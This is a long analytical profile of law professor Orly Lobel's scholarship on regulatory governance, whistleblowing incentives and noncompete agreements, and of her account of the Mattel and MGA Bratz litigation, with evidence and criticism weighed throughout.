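# Orly Lobel: her career in employment and innovation law, and how she came to write about AI and equality

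## Education, academic posts and early scholarship

Orly Lobel is a law professor at the University of San Diego who writes about employment, intellectual property and technology. She has published three books for general readers. In *Talent Wants to Be Free* (2013), she argues that companies and regions do better when workers can take their skills elsewhere. *You Don't Own Me* (2017) is about the court fight between the toymakers Mattel and MGA over the Bratz dolls. In *The Equality Machine* (2022), she argues for using artificial intelligence and other digital technology to reduce inequality. Before the first book, she had spent more than a decade writing for other academics, mostly about how governments should regulate work.

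Most of these details about Lobel's training come from her CV, which the University of San Diego publishes. She earned her first law degree, an LL.B., at Tel Aviv University in 1998, finishing first in her class. She then clerked in 1998–99 for Justice Itzhak Zamir of Israel's Supreme Court, a scholar of administrative law, which governs public agencies. She also served as a commander in Unit 8200 of Israeli military intelligence.

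Lobel went to Harvard Law School on a Fulbright scholarship and earned an LL.M., a master's degree in law, in 2000 and an S.J.D. in 2006. The S.J.D., or Doctor of Juridical Science, is a research doctorate for people who already hold a law degree. Candidates write a dissertation, and most want to teach. Her examination fields included regulatory innovation and "work and social policy", which fairly describe what she published for the next several years.

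While working on her doctorate, Lobel held fellowships at Harvard's ethics center (2001–02), its center for research on nonprofit organisations (2002–04) and its center for international affairs (2004–05). She taught a Harvard workshop on new approaches to regulating work in spring 2004 and lectured at Yale Law School in 2004–05. The University of San Diego School of Law hired her as an assistant professor in 2005. She became an associate professor in 2007 and has held chaired professorships since 2009, including the Don Weckstein chair in employment and labor law from 2012 to 2019. In 2019 she moved to the Warren Distinguished Professorship, which her CV describes as the school's highest permanent endowed chair.

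Since 2022 she has also been the first director of the Center for Employment and Labor Policy (CELP), which the law school founded that year. In May 2024 CELP hosted a small annual gathering of employment scholars, and that September it ran a national colloquium with California Western School of Law, where newer and established academics presented work in progress. Its faculty teach employment law and publish on discrimination, labor markets and contracts that restrict workers. They also do policy work. According to the University of San Diego's *Center for Employment and Labor Policy* page, Lobel was the main drafter of Senate Bill 699, a California law against contracts that keep workers from joining a competitor. The university's *Honors and Affiliations* page still listed her as Warren Distinguished Professor in June 2026, and CELP's page gave both titles that September.

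Other scholars cite Lobel heavily. *10 most-cited Labor & Employment Law faculty in the U.S., 2019-2023*, which Brian Leiter of the University of Chicago Law School posted on Leiter Reports on 30 October 2024, ranks her first with about 500 citations, ahead of Cynthia Estlund of New York University with 460 and Catherine Fisk of Berkeley with 440. Leiter used figures that Gregory Sisk of the University of St. Thomas compiles every three years, according to UCLA Law's *Scholarly impact rankings* page. The main list covers only people who draw roughly three-quarters of their citations from this field, so Richard Epstein, with 1,500 citations across several fields, appears in a separate group. San Diego's page on CELP describes Lobel as the second most cited scholar in the field, so her place near the top is more certain than her exact rank. Citation counts also include work by colleagues who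 disagree with her.

### New governance and worker safety

Lobel called her dissertation *Administrative Governance and Workplace Regulation*. Regulatory theorists of the time used "governance" in a particular sense. In *The Renew Deal*, Lobel (2004) collected more than twenty labels that legal scholars had coined for related ideas, including "soft law", "responsive regulation" and "democratic experimentalism", and argued that the ideas belonged to a single school, now usually called new governance. The paper's title plays on the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's 1930s programme, which created much of the modern US system of regulatory agencies.

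In the New Deal model, as Lobel describes it, experts in a central agency write uniform rules, inspectors look for violations, and violators face penalties. A company's only real decision is whether to comply, and it has reason to keep quiet about its problems, since anything it discloses may become evidence against it. Under new governance, the agency sets goals and leaves companies, unions and community groups much of the work of deciding how to meet them. It issues more guidance and fewer binding commands, collects and compares results from many places, and spreads the methods that seem to work. Lobel calls this coordinating job "orchestration". It separates her position from plain deregulation, because the state remains responsible for the outcome even though it gives up some control over the means.

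Lobel gives two reasons for preferring a regulatory system designed to be revised over one of fixed rules. The first is that work had changed, and rules written for large, stable industrial firms fit badly once employers outsourced more jobs, hired more part-time staff and reorganised more often. The second is that fixed rules are hard to correct. If a standard turns out to be wrong, the agency must repeat the whole slow process of rulemaking, while a system designed for revision can be corrected as it operates.

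Her most detailed example is worker safety. Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) under a 1970 statute, and in its early years the agency largely followed the New Deal model. It wrote universal standards, for instance on exposure to toxic substances, sent inspectors to work sites more or less at random, and prosecuted violators. Industry challenged the agency in court, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck down its limit on benzene, holding that OSHA must establish a "significant risk" before issuing a standard of that kind. Scholars came to treat OSHA as a textbook case of regulatory failure, and some critics wanted to abolish it.

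Under California's Cooperative Compliance Program, unions and employers negotiated safety requirements through collective bargaining, and joint committees of workers and managers took over much of the inspection and enforcement. The state agency did not intervene as long as accidents kept falling. The sociologist Joseph Rees studied the programme on construction projects and found significantly lower accident rates there than at companies under ordinary regulation. A federal scheme, the Voluntary Protection Program, similarly excused companies with exemplary safety records from routine inspections. The Department of Labor reported that the rate of injuries and illnesses that caused lost workdays had dropped 47 percent at sites that cooperated with it voluntarily.

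These numbers are weaker than they look because neither comparison can separate the effect of cooperation from the kind of employer that signs up. A company that qualifies for the federal scheme by having an exemplary record was already safer than most, and the California model needs a union and a management willing to bargain with it. The examples do show that such arrangements can run for years on dangerous work sites without an obvious collapse in safety, which is useful to know but less than the enthusiasts wanted to show.

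A year later, Lobel (2005) returned to the subject in *Interlocking regulatory and industrial relations*, treating the pressure for more flexible and participatory policy as a chance to rethink the law's habit of setting the parties against each other. She objected to the common practice of associating law with conflict and cooperation with informality. The California programme shows why this is misleading, because its joint committees cooperated under legal authority while an agency monitored the accident figures.

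The most damaging published objection to self-regulation is that companies will fake compliance. Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, made this case in an article with "cosmetic compliance" in its title, and Susan Bisom-Rapp raised similar doubts about anti-discrimination training. Their concern is with how courts reward effort. In two cases from the late 1990s, the Supreme Court let employers cite internal policies and good-faith compliance efforts in their defence, against sexual harassment suits in one case and against punitive damages for discrimination in the other. A company can therefore write a code of conduct, run a training day, change nothing else, and still be better placed in court. There is some evidence that this happens. In a 2002 study of workplace safety, Marie McKendall and colleagues found that firms with internal compliance programmes had more willful and repeated violations,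 and they suspected that managers were using the programmes as cover. The correlation is unfavourable to self-regulation, though it has other possible explanations, such as firms adopting programmes because they are already in trouble.

Lobel reported these criticisms in *The Renew Deal* and conceded a good deal. She replied that the anti-discrimination programmes had mostly grown up without orchestration, since employers adopted them voluntarily or out of fear of lawsuits and no agency checked systematically whether they worked. She also accepted the legal scholar David Dana's point that companies bargain over alternatives to regulation only because ordinary regulation would otherwise apply.

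That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to carry out than it first appears, because an agency must keep its capacity to inspect and punish while also learning to advise, compare and coordinate. Lobel saw unequal power as a further difficulty. Collaboration will sometimes leave one side worse off, and she thought it irresponsible to recommend the model while ignoring those who lose. She also warned that flexible arrangements could give more to those who already had the most. Her article contains no general test for telling in advance which collaborations will have these effects.

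*The Renew Deal* has held up better as a description of where policy was heading. In *Regulation and the Collapse of the New Deal Order*, Schiller (2017) also treats new governance as a distinct successor to New Deal thinking and traces its influence on American regulatory policy through the 1990s and 2000s. His subtitle, which ends "Love the Market", suggests a less favorable view of the same change.

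### Activism and whistleblowing

Lobel had "The Paradox of Extra-Legal Activism" in manuscript by 2003 and published it in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2007. It addresses the view that reformers should stop bothering with courts and legislatures, a conclusion they may draw if government shares its work with private groups. Many scholars sympathetic to social movements had grown disillusioned with legal reform. They argued that litigation uses up a movement's money and energy, reduces its demands to what a judge can grant, and lets people mistake a courtroom victory for a change in their lives. They thought it better to organise communities and build institutions outside the law.

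Lobel accepted much of the critique of legal reform but rejected the alternative of working outside the law. Community organising also takes money and energy, and a voluntary code of conduct can also weaken a demand for change without changing anything. Nor can a movement fully escape the law, because legal rules already shape the markets, workplaces and associations in which it operates. The paradox is that critics who saw clearly how legal reform can be captured trusted the alternatives too easily. The article drew published responses from two other law professors, Scott Cummings and Robert Fellmeth. Its caution was also needed in *The Renew Deal*, which at times makes much of how new its own model is.

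Self-regulation works only if someone inside the organisation speaks up when it fails. Lobel and Yuval Feldman, an Israeli legal scholar who runs behavioural experiments, went on to study what makes employees do that.

In "The Incentives Matrix", published in the *Texas Law Review* in 2010, Feldman and Lobel used a series of experimental surveys of more than 2,000 employees to compare four legal devices for encouraging people to report illegal conduct at work: a cash reward, protection against retaliation, a legal duty to report, and liability for staying silent. Cash rewards proved unreliable. When the misconduct already offended people's sense of right and wrong, a reward could be unnecessary or could even make them less willing to report, apparently because payment changed what the act meant to them. The practical advice is to match the incentive to the offence instead of assuming that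 a bigger reward always produces more reports. The surveys measured what people expected they would do, and employees who risk their income or a conflict with a supervisor may behave differently. The finding is therefore better evidence about motives than about how many reports a given statute would generate.

### Contracts over what workers know

Around the same time, Lobel was moving toward the subject of her first popular book, the control employers keep over people who leave. She later called this field human capital law, meaning the rules and contracts that determine who controls workers' skills, knowledge and ideas. Four terms from this field recur in her work, and the example of an imaginary chemist at a paint company is enough to explain them.

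A noncompete agreement bars an employee from working for a competitor, or starting one, after leaving a job. A chemist who has signed one may have to wait a year or move to another industry, even if she never intends to reveal her employer's secrets. A nondisclosure agreement, or NDA, lets her work for a competitor but forbids her to reveal specified information, which can include nontechnical matters such as pay or complaints of harassment.

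An invention assignment agreement gives the employer ownership of what an employee invents or creates. If a chemist develops a pigment at work, it belongs to the company. The agreement may also be written broadly enough to cover something she devised at home on a Sunday. Whether a court will enforce such a clause depends on the state and the wording.

A trade secret is commercially valuable information, such as the formula for the company's best-selling paint, that the law protects because its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unlike the other three, it is not a contract term, so the chemist can be liable for taking the formula to a rival even if she never signed anything. She may still take her general skill as a chemist with her. Much of the litigation in this field is about how to distinguish the secret from the skill, and employers often use a noncompete agreement to avoid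 that dispute.

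## Talent Wants to Be Free and the law of noncompete agreements

In *Talent Wants to Be Free* (Yale University Press, 2013), Lobel argues that the law gives employers too much control over people who leave. Her main target is noncompete agreements, but she also objects to broad NDAs, invention assignment agreements and sweeping trade secret claims. Estimates of how many people work under a noncompete vary. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, applied an 18 percent estimate to the US labor force to get 30.3 million people. The economist Kate Reinmuth told Smith (2026), in *Noncompetes and the spread of ideas*, that the figure is roughly 30 to 45 percent of private-sector workers.

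### The argument for letting people go

The usual defence of noncompetes is that they protect investment. When a company trains an engineer or shares its research with her, she may take what she has learned to a competitor that paid for none of it. If the company cannot prevent this, the theory goes, it will spend less on training and research.

*An Interview with Orly Lobel* (Brennan-Marquez and Lobel, 2013) discusses the weak points of *Talent Wants to Be Free* in some detail. In it, Lobel grants that companies would invest less if departing employees faced no limits at all, and that a firm without noncompetes may confine its most sensitive process to the founder and a partner, even where the work would go better if more people understood it. She disputes how much this matters. Most training happens anyway, because an untrained employee is of little use, and she thinks narrow trade secret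 and patent laws already struck a fair balance.

Lobel weighs that limited benefit against the effect on employees who stay. In her view, employees work better when an employer gives them reasons to stay than when it threatens to sue them for leaving. Lobel and Amir (2013) tested this in *Driving Performance* with an experiment that simulated a job market. Participants who worked under a restriction modelled on a noncompete, which limited what they could do afterwards, did significantly worse on their tasks.

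In comparisons of real companies, employers who use noncompetes may also treat people badly in other ways. Lobel and Amir avoided this problem in their experiment by imposing the restriction themselves. But a short online task leaves out nearly everything that makes up a career, including promotion, loyalty to colleagues and the prospect of a raise. An employer who saw performance suffer could offer a bonus, which might restore it over several years.

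People must also notice a restriction before it can discourage them. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) made about 14,000 real job offers to freelance recruiters and, in some contracts, left the noncompete on page seven, where such clauses usually appear. Half of the workers who opened those contracts spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page. The loss of motivation that Lobel and Amir measured is therefore most plausible for people who know what they have signed, such as an executive with a lawyer or an engineer whose colleague has received a threatening letter.

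Lobel also argues that noncompetes stop knowledge from spreading. People who change jobs take skills and contacts with them, and the companies they join combine these with what their own staff know. A noncompete blocks this exchange, even though much of what people bring is clearly not secret. It also favours established companies, because a big employer can promise to cover a recruit's legal costs, while someone starting a business has to bear the risk alone.

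Lobel also argues that a company can gain when an employee leaves. In *Free Your Talent and the Rest Will Follow* (2013), an essay for the Foundation for Economic Education, she pointed to Microsoft and Capital One, which maintain networks of former employees and rehire some of the best. A former employee may also become a customer or a source of news about the industry. And when the company is hiring, it can recruit from workers who are free to leave their employers.

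Lobel uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why companies need a law to make them adopt openness even though they benefit from it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Two software companies in the same city, for example, would both do well if engineers could move freely between them. But each would do even better, at least for a while, if it could hire the other's engineers while keeping its own from leaving. So both use noncompetes, and neither can hire from the other. A ban solves this problem because neither company has to give up its noncompetes before the other does.

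This is a good argument for a law, but it fits poorly with the advice to managers that fills much of the book. If a single company gains by letting employees leave, its managers only need persuading. If it gains only when its competitors do the same, a manager who follows Lobel's advice in a state that enforces noncompetes may lose staff. Brennan-Marquez suggested to her that a dominant company could accept all her evidence about regions and still find her proposals contrary to its interests. Lobel did not disagree, and added a caution from Ronald Gilson, a law professor, that a company may be "rationally myopic", caring more about surviving the next few years than about the long-run health of its industry. She still thought most companies that expect to lose from mobility are mistaken.

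The sharpest published criticism of the book, IPWatchdog's *A Provocative Idea That Turns Out to be Wrong* (2015), disputed the same claim. The reviewer, who wrote a treatise on trade secrets, agreed that noncompetes deserve criticism but found no proof that former employers benefit when employees leave. Lobel had cited research showing that companies and their former employees keep citing each other's patents. The reviewer noted that this shows knowledge moving in both directions, but not whether the company is better off than if the employee had stayed.

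The reviewer also checked some of her examples and found problems. Lobel had described Syntex, a drug company in Palo Alto, as one that prospers while giving its employees free rein. But Roche had bought Syntex in 1994, and Syntex's former general counsel said the company had required everyone to sign NDAs and invention assignments. Lobel had also written that Silicon Valley sees relatively few trade secret disputes, but California had 16 percent of the country's state-court trade secret filings between 1995 and 2009, more than any other state. That figure is less damaging than it sounds, since California also has the most people and a very large technology industry, but it doesn't support her claim.

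His most important objection was that Lobel treats NDAs and invention assignments as if they did the same harm as noncompetes. Evidence against one kind of contract does not necessarily apply to the others, and most of the evidence since then concerns noncompetes.

### California and Massachusetts

Lobel's best-known example compares Silicon Valley with the Route 128 corridor around Boston. In the 1970s, both had strong universities and many skilled engineers, but Route 128 had about three times as many technology jobs. Silicon Valley later overtook it in jobs, start-ups, pay and inventions.

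AnnaLee Saxenian attributed the difference between Silicon Valley and Route 128 mainly to culture and business organisation. Engineers in Silicon Valley moved often among loosely connected companies and discussed their work with competitors, while Route 128 had large, self-contained firms that prized loyalty and secrecy. In 1999, Gilson proposed that some of these differences stemmed from law. California has refused since 1872 to enforce most contracts that stop people from practising their trade, while Massachusetts enforced noncompetes. On his account, the California statute happened to solve the prisoner's dilemma that Lobel later described. Gilson warned that the lesson might not apply elsewhere, but Lobel has been much more willing to generalise it.

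In her FEE essay, Lobel added newer research. One study of the 20 largest metropolitan areas found that people in high-tech communities throughout California changed jobs more often than those in other states, which suggests a statewide cause. Lee Fleming and Koen Frenken used almost three million patents to map which inventors had worked together. They found that small groups in Silicon Valley began to join into one large network around 1990, and by the new century it included almost half of the area's inventors. The same change happened later in Boston and was less dramatic.

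None of this isolates the effect of the noncompete rule, and critics have offered several other explanations. Boston's companies specialised in minicomputers, which the personal computer displaced, and that could alone account for much of the decline. Job-hopping was common on Route 128 too. California's ban was also less complete than this account implies. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that the statute allowed narrow restraints, an exception the state's Supreme Court did not reject until 2008, and employers could also use deferred pay or the threat of a trade secret suit to keep people from leaving. Boston later recovered, particularly in the life sciences. Lobel's essay cites a 2013 ranking that placed it third among the country's most inventive cities, just behind San Diego and San Francisco.

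Michigan is a better test because the law changed within a single state. Michigan banned noncompetes until 1985, when legislators repealed the ban as part of a wider antitrust reform. Matt Marx and his colleagues found that inventors in Michigan then changed employers less often, and that the best of them became more likely to leave the state, mostly for California. But this evidence comes from only one state, and many people had reasons to leave Michigan in the late 1980s that had nothing to do with contract law.

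### The case for noncompetes and the newer evidence

The best argument for noncompetes is that they make an employee's promise to stay believable. An engineer may sincerely intend to stay for five years, but an employer cannot know that, and few engineers could afford to post a bond. If she signs a noncompete, the company may hire her when it would otherwise have turned her away, or show her research it would have kept from her. A new employer can still pay the old one to waive the restriction. If a ban on noncompetes discourages companies from hiring and training people, there will be fewer trained people to start new companies.

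Noncompetes also have a practical advantage over NDAs, because it is much easier to prove that an employee has joined a competitor than that she has taken secrets. An employee who means to take secrets usually plans it quietly, so her former employer has little evidence and faces a slow, uncertain lawsuit. Ted Sichelman, who directs the intellectual property center at Lobel's law school, cited the need to protect trade secrets when he argued against her in the *Wall Street Journal*. *Should Noncompete Clauses for Executives Be Legal?* (Sichelman and Lobel, 2021) dealt with the hardest case for a complete ban, since executives know the most and can best afford legal advice.

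People who hold this view generally favour the traditional rule in most states over enforcing every noncompete. Under that rule, a judge considers whether the length, area and range of jobs covered are reasonable. When Lobel wrote her book, the evidence was arguably not good enough to settle the matter, but it has since improved considerably.

Reinmuth and her co-author Emma Rockall studied 26 occasions between 1991 and 2016 when a state made noncompetes easier or harder to enforce. They compared the change in each state's patenting with the change in states whose rules stayed the same. This avoids the main weakness of the Silicon Valley story, because permanent differences between two states cannot explain a change that begins when one of them alters its law. Smith reports that when a state made noncompetes easier to enforce by a typical amount, patenting five years later was about 14 percent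 lower than it would otherwise have been.

Before 2004, an Ohio employer who wanted existing staff to sign a noncompete had to give them something in return, such as a raise. That year the state's Supreme Court ruled that letting them keep their jobs was enough. To estimate what would have happened without the ruling, Reinmuth and Rockall built a "synthetic" Ohio from states with stable noncompete rules. Patenting in the real Ohio fell well below that estimate, and far fewer inventors moved between companies within the state.

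In their original paper, *Innovation through Inventor Mobility* (2023), Reinmuth and Rockall found larger losses among the most novel patents. A shortage of new companies could not explain the whole decline, and they concluded that knowledge was probably spreading less, which is close to the mechanism Lobel proposed.

Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, because a company that trusts its noncompetes might keep an invention secret instead of patenting it. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) examined this possibility in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* and concluded that the drop in patents reflected a real loss of innovation. They also found that companies spend more on research when noncompetes are easier to enforce. The traditional theory is therefore right about investment but wrong that more research spending must produce more innovation,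 since the extra money did not make up for inventors changing jobs less and founding fewer companies.

The most direct evidence on trade secrets comes from recruiters whom Cowgill and colleagues hired. The work gave the recruiters confidential information about one finance company's candidates and pay, and a competitor later offered them jobs. Removing the noncompete raised the number who went to the competitor by 36 to 52 percent and their total earnings from the two companies by 12 to 17 percent, with no detectable increase in leaked secrets. Workers who could plainly see the noncompete were 15 percent less likely to accept the first job, about the same effect as a wage cut of $12 an hour. Higher pay did not make people more willing to sign.

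The workers did real work for companies, so this is a stronger test than Lobel and Amir's. But the initial task paid for at most an hour and involved no costly training, so the result doesn't show whether a drug company would cut its research budget. Because all the workers had also signed an NDA, the result supports getting rid of noncompetes while keeping NDAs. That is narrower than the book's attack on both, and close to what the hostile reviewer had wanted Lobel to argue.

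In *The Economics of Noncompete Clauses*, a review of the field for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Starr (2026) concluded that widespread use and enforcement of noncompetes reduce mobility, wages, innovation and entrepreneurship, and that less restrictive contracts often seem to protect employers well enough. Starr took part in much of this research, including the recruiter experiment, so he was partly reviewing his own work.

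On balance, the evidence now favours Lobel on how noncompetes affect the public. Making them easier to enforce appears to reduce innovation, and weaker enforcement would probably increase it in many states. The evidence for a total ban is thinner, because most of the legal changes economists have studied adjusted how readily courts enforce these agreements. None of the evidence shows that the typical company gains when a valued employee leaves.

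### From the book to legislation

Lobel has spent much of the time since 2013 trying to change the law, though her account of what she achieved should be read with some caution. Her CV on the University of San Diego's site lists an invitation to speak about the book at the White House in August 2016. That October the Obama administration called on states to restrict noncompetes, asking among other things that judges stop rewriting overbroad agreements to make them enforceable. A biographical note in a later report describes the call as the result of her advice. The timing is consistent with this, but the Treasury had published its own critical study of noncompetes that year, and officials were clearly not relying on Lobel alone.

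Lobel wrote the later report, *Supporting Talent Mobility and Enhancing Human Capital* (Lemley and Lobel, 2021), with Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School for the incoming Biden administration. They argued that the states could not solve the problem one at a time. National employers use the same contract everywhere, and when a worker moves to a state that does not enforce noncompetes, each side hurries to sue in the court that favours it. They also cited a study of Hawaii's 2015 ban on noncompetes for technology workers, which found that mobility rose by 11 percent and pay for new hires by 4 percent.

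They mainly proposed a national ban. They suggested that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, could impose one without waiting for Congress by using its power over "unfair methods of competition". If a full ban proved impossible, they would begin with low-wage workers. They also wanted the government to stop buying from companies that use noncompetes and to require employers to tell staff in writing of their right to leave.

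In July 2021 President Biden signed an executive order on competition that encouraged the FTC to consider a rule against unfair noncompetes. Lobel's CV describes the order as "largely adopting" the report's recommendations. The order did adopt the best-known one, but not the proposed limits on government contractors. The idea of an FTC rule also predates the report. The Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group, petitioned for one in 2019, and the commission held a meeting on the subject in 2020, both of which Lemley and Lobel cite. Lobel says she advised the FTC in 2020 and 2022. It is reasonable to count her among the people who advanced the idea, but these events do not show that the order would have been different without her.

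California courts rarely enforce noncompetes, but employers there put them in contracts about as often as employers elsewhere, and workers who do not know the law may obey them. Some companies also had employees sign in another state and then sued them there. Senate Bill 699, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2023, added section 16600.5 to the state's Business and Professions Code. Under this section, a noncompete that is void under California law is unenforceable wherever and whenever the employee signed it, and employers may not enter into one or try to enforce it, even if the job was outside California. Employees, former employees and applicants can sue for damages or a court order, and recover their legal fees if they win.

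The university credits Lobel as the main drafter, and according to her CV she led the drafting of a 2023 California bill on competition. Both claims come from her or her employer, but they are specific, and the text somewhat resembles her earlier work. The 2021 report recommended letting workers claim damages merely for being asked to sign an overly broad noncompete. The statute's reach is less certain, because a judge in Florida or Texas may still apply local law to a contract signed there.

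The FTC adopted its national ban in April 2024. The rule would have prohibited almost all new noncompetes and cancelled most existing ones, though senior executives' existing agreements could remain in force. It went further than Lemley and Lobel, who had suggested that the FTC ban noncompetes "in appropriate circumstances", such as in markets with few employers. Lobel welcomed the rule in the *Harvard Business Review*, and her CV lists briefs and comments supporting it.

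The FTC's noncompete rule never took effect. Ryan, a tax services company, sued, and on 20 August 2024 the federal district court for the Northern District of Texas set the rule aside nationwide. Judge Ada Brown held that Congress had not given the FTC power to issue binding rules of this kind about unfair competition, and that the commission had not justified so broad a ban. Her ruling rejected the legal route set out in the 2021 report. The FTC appealed to the Fifth Circuit, but after the change of administration it abandoned the appeal in September 2025 and said it would challenge noncompetes employer by employer.

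The ban was still void in October 2026, so regulating noncompetes was mainly left to the states. About a dozen states had banned them for some or all workers by 2024. Starr's review supports Lemley and Lobel's complaint about this arrangement: one state's rules affect workers in others, and even noncompetes that no court would enforce change how people behave.

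## You Don't Own Me and the Barbie and Bratz lawsuit

In *You Don't Own Me*, which W. W. Norton published in November 2017, Lobel turned from noncompetes to invention assignment agreements. The book follows one dispute over whether the toymaker Mattel owned the Bratz dolls because one of its Barbie designers had thought of them. Lobel had told the story briefly in *Talent Wants to Be Free*. For the new book, she went through court records and interviewed lawyers, jurors, executives and the judge who wrote the main appeal opinion.

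### Carter Bryant's drawings and the first trial

Carter Bryant designed clothes and hairstyles for the expensive Barbies that Mattel sells to collectors. He took a year's leave in 1998 and later said he had the idea for Bratz then. In 1999 he signed the employment agreement that the two companies later argued about for years.

Alex Kozinski, then chief judge of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, described what happened next in *Mattel, Inc. v. MGA Entertainment, Inc.* (2010). In August 2000, while still working for Mattel, Bryant pitched the dolls to two employees of a competitor, MGA Entertainment, and then to its chief executive, Isaac Larian. He brought sketches and a crude dummy made of a doll's head from a Mattel bin, a Barbie body and Ken's boots. On 4 October he signed a consulting agreement with MGA and gave Mattel two weeks' notice. He worked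 for both companies until he left Mattel on 19 October, and during that time he helped a freelance sculptor make an early "sculpt", a plastic doll body with no paint, hair or clothes.

MGA launched Bratz in 2001 and kept Bryant's part in it secret. Sales grew from $97 million that year to $1 billion by the end of 2003, according to a passage from *You Don't Own Me* that Frost (2018) quotes in her review. Mattel eventually found out, and the lawsuits began in 2004.

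Bryant settled with Mattel just before the first trial in 2008, and MGA went to trial without him. Judge Stephen Larson told the jury that Bryant's agreement had assigned his ideas to Mattel, so the jurors only had to decide which ideas he had come up with while he worked there. They found that he had thought of the names "Bratz" and "Jade" and made the sketches and the sculpt during that time.

According to Lobel's *The New Cognitive Property* (2015), the jury awarded Mattel $100 million. Only $10 million of this was for copyright infringement, for which Mattel had wanted more than $1 billion. Judge Larson's orders were worth far more to the company. He transferred all the Bratz trademarks to Mattel and barred MGA from making almost all of the female Bratz dolls.

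### What the appeals court decided

MGA appealed, and in 2010 the Ninth Circuit threw out both of Larson's orders.

Bryant had assigned his "inventions" to Mattel. Under the agreement these included designs, processes, know-how and discoveries, "whether patentable or unpatentable", but the list did not mention ideas. Kozinski thought the wording could support either side. A design or a formula is concrete, while an idea may exist only in someone's head. But know-how is not very concrete either, and Bryant had assigned whatever he "conceived" as well as what he made. Mattel had other employees sign agreements that did list ideas, which suggests that "inventions" alone left them out. However, a Mattel executive had testified that designers commonly understood such terms to cover ideas. Kozinski concluded that Larson should not have told the jury that the wording was clear.

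Kozinski held that Mattel could not take the whole brand even if it owned the two names. Someone who gets a house by fraud must give up the profit when property prices rise, since he did nothing to earn it, but an artist who gets paints by fraud can keep the valuable portrait he makes with them. MGA was more like the artist, because it had built the two names into several lines of dolls, video games and a film.

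The companies also disagreed about whether Mattel owned what Bryant made on evenings and weekends. He had assigned inventions made "at any time during my employment", which could mean the whole period he worked for Mattel or only his working hours. One employee testified that many colleagues moonlighted and that she understood they owned what they designed at home. Another thought everything belonged to Mattel. Kozinski found this wording ambiguous too and left it for a jury. A California statute protects inventions that employees make entirely on their own time and without the employer's equipment or trade secrets, but not if they relate to the employer's business, as a fashion doll almost certainly would to Mattel's.

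Even if Mattel owned the drawings, it could not own the idea of a stylish doll with a big head and an attitude, because copyright protects only the particular way someone expresses an idea. The fewer ways there are to express an idea, the closer a copy must be to infringe. Kozinski saw few ways to sculpt such a doll, since a fashion doll with too large a head looks freakish, and held that only a "virtually identical" body would infringe the sculpt. Designers have much more choice over a finished doll's face paint, hair and clothes, so the drawings got broader protection, against any doll that was "substantially similar" after the court had set aside the ideas the doll and drawings shared. Some of the first four Bratz dolls might infringe under that test, but Kozinski could not see how most of the later ones would, because their clothes and hair were nothing like what Bryant had drawn.

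The ruling was a big win for MGA but did much less for employees. Kozinski held that Bryant's contract did not clearly give Mattel his ideas and weekend work. He did not hold that Bryant owned Bratz, or that an employer may not claim such ideas and work by contract.

### The retrial and the money

Judge David Carter presided over the second trial, in 2011, and by then MGA was also accusing Mattel of stealing its trade secrets. Mattel had sent employees to toy fairs to pose as buyers and get into competitors' private showrooms. The jury rejected Mattel's copyright claim and awarded MGA $88.5 million for the stolen secrets. Carter reduced that award to $85 million, according to the summary of his order in Midpage's *Mattel Inc v. MGA Entertainment*. Because the jurors had found the theft wilful and malicious, he added another $85 million as punishment and about $2.5 million for legal costs.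 He also ordered Mattel to pay $137.4 million towards MGA's cost of defending against Mattel's claims, for a total of about $310 million, according to the *Los Angeles Times* report *Mattel must pay MGA $310 million in Bratz case*.

Mattel did not challenge the copyright verdict, but it appealed the rest. Kozinski (2013), in *Mattel, Inc., et al v. MGA Entertainment, Inc., et al*, threw out the trade secret award for a procedural reason. MGA had made its claim in 2010, and Mattel argued that the three-year time limit had passed. Carter had allowed the claim as a response to Mattel's own claim that departing employees had taken secrets to MGA. Kozinski ruled that spying at toy fairs was a separate matter, so the claim should not have reached that jury. He did not decide whether Mattel had stolen anything, and he left MGA free to sue again. MGA did so in state court, where the case still had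 no trial date in January 2018.

Kozinski upheld the $137 million in fees and costs, so the federal litigation ended with no damages for either company and a payment towards MGA's legal bills. Lobel put the two sides' combined legal expenses at more than $600 million, according to a *Wall Street Journal* review excerpted on her website, under *About "You Don't Own Me"*. Lobel says that Bryant, who had invented the dolls, ended up penniless.

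### Who owns an employee's ideas

In the book, Lobel argues that companies can too easily claim whatever their employees think of, even at night and on weekends, and that this hurts innovation as well as the employees. Mattel paid Bryant a salary but no royalties on his designs. Some other countries require companies to give employees a share of the profits from their inventions, and Lobel thinks the United States should learn from them.

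She had made the legal argument more fully in "The New Cognitive Property", in the *Texas Law Review*. Patent and copyright law give people temporary control over finished work and deliberately leave abstract ideas free. Lobel argues that employers now use contracts and trade secret law to control what goes into that work as well, such as skills, know-how and professional relationships. She calls this "cognitive property" and thinks the law should treat human capital as a shared public resource.

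One of her examples is Evan Brown, a Texas programmer who had spent more than two decades thinking about a problem in adapting old software to new hardware. He said he solved it while driving one weekend. Brown offered to share the profits with his employer, which fired him and sued. After seven years a court awarded the company the entire idea, and he spent several months commuting to its offices to write the program without pay. Lobel points out that he would have been better off resigning and telling no one.

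Some agreements even cover what people invent after they leave. In 2012 South Carolina's Supreme Court let the manufacturer Milliken keep the rights to a fibre that a scientist invented in the months after he resigned. His contract covered related inventions for a year after he left, which the court thought reasonable.

Lobel finds the ruling in the Bratz appeal inconsistent. Kozinski insisted that ideas must stay free under copyright law, but accepted that an employer could own them by contract if its lawyers drafted the contract more carefully. Google's standard agreement, which she quotes, includes "ideas" and "concepts" and covers "off-duty hours". If Bryant had signed an agreement like Google's, MGA would have lost its two best arguments about the contract.

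The inconsistency is smaller than she suggests. A copyright can be enforced against anyone who copies the work, while Bryant's contract bound only him and exposed MGA to legal claims because it had dealt with him. Mattel could not have used the contract against another toymaker that thought of similar dolls independently. Calling both the copyright and the contract property makes them sound more alike than they are. Still, such a contract can keep an idea off the market if the person who thought of it is the only one likely to develop it, which was roughly Brown's position.

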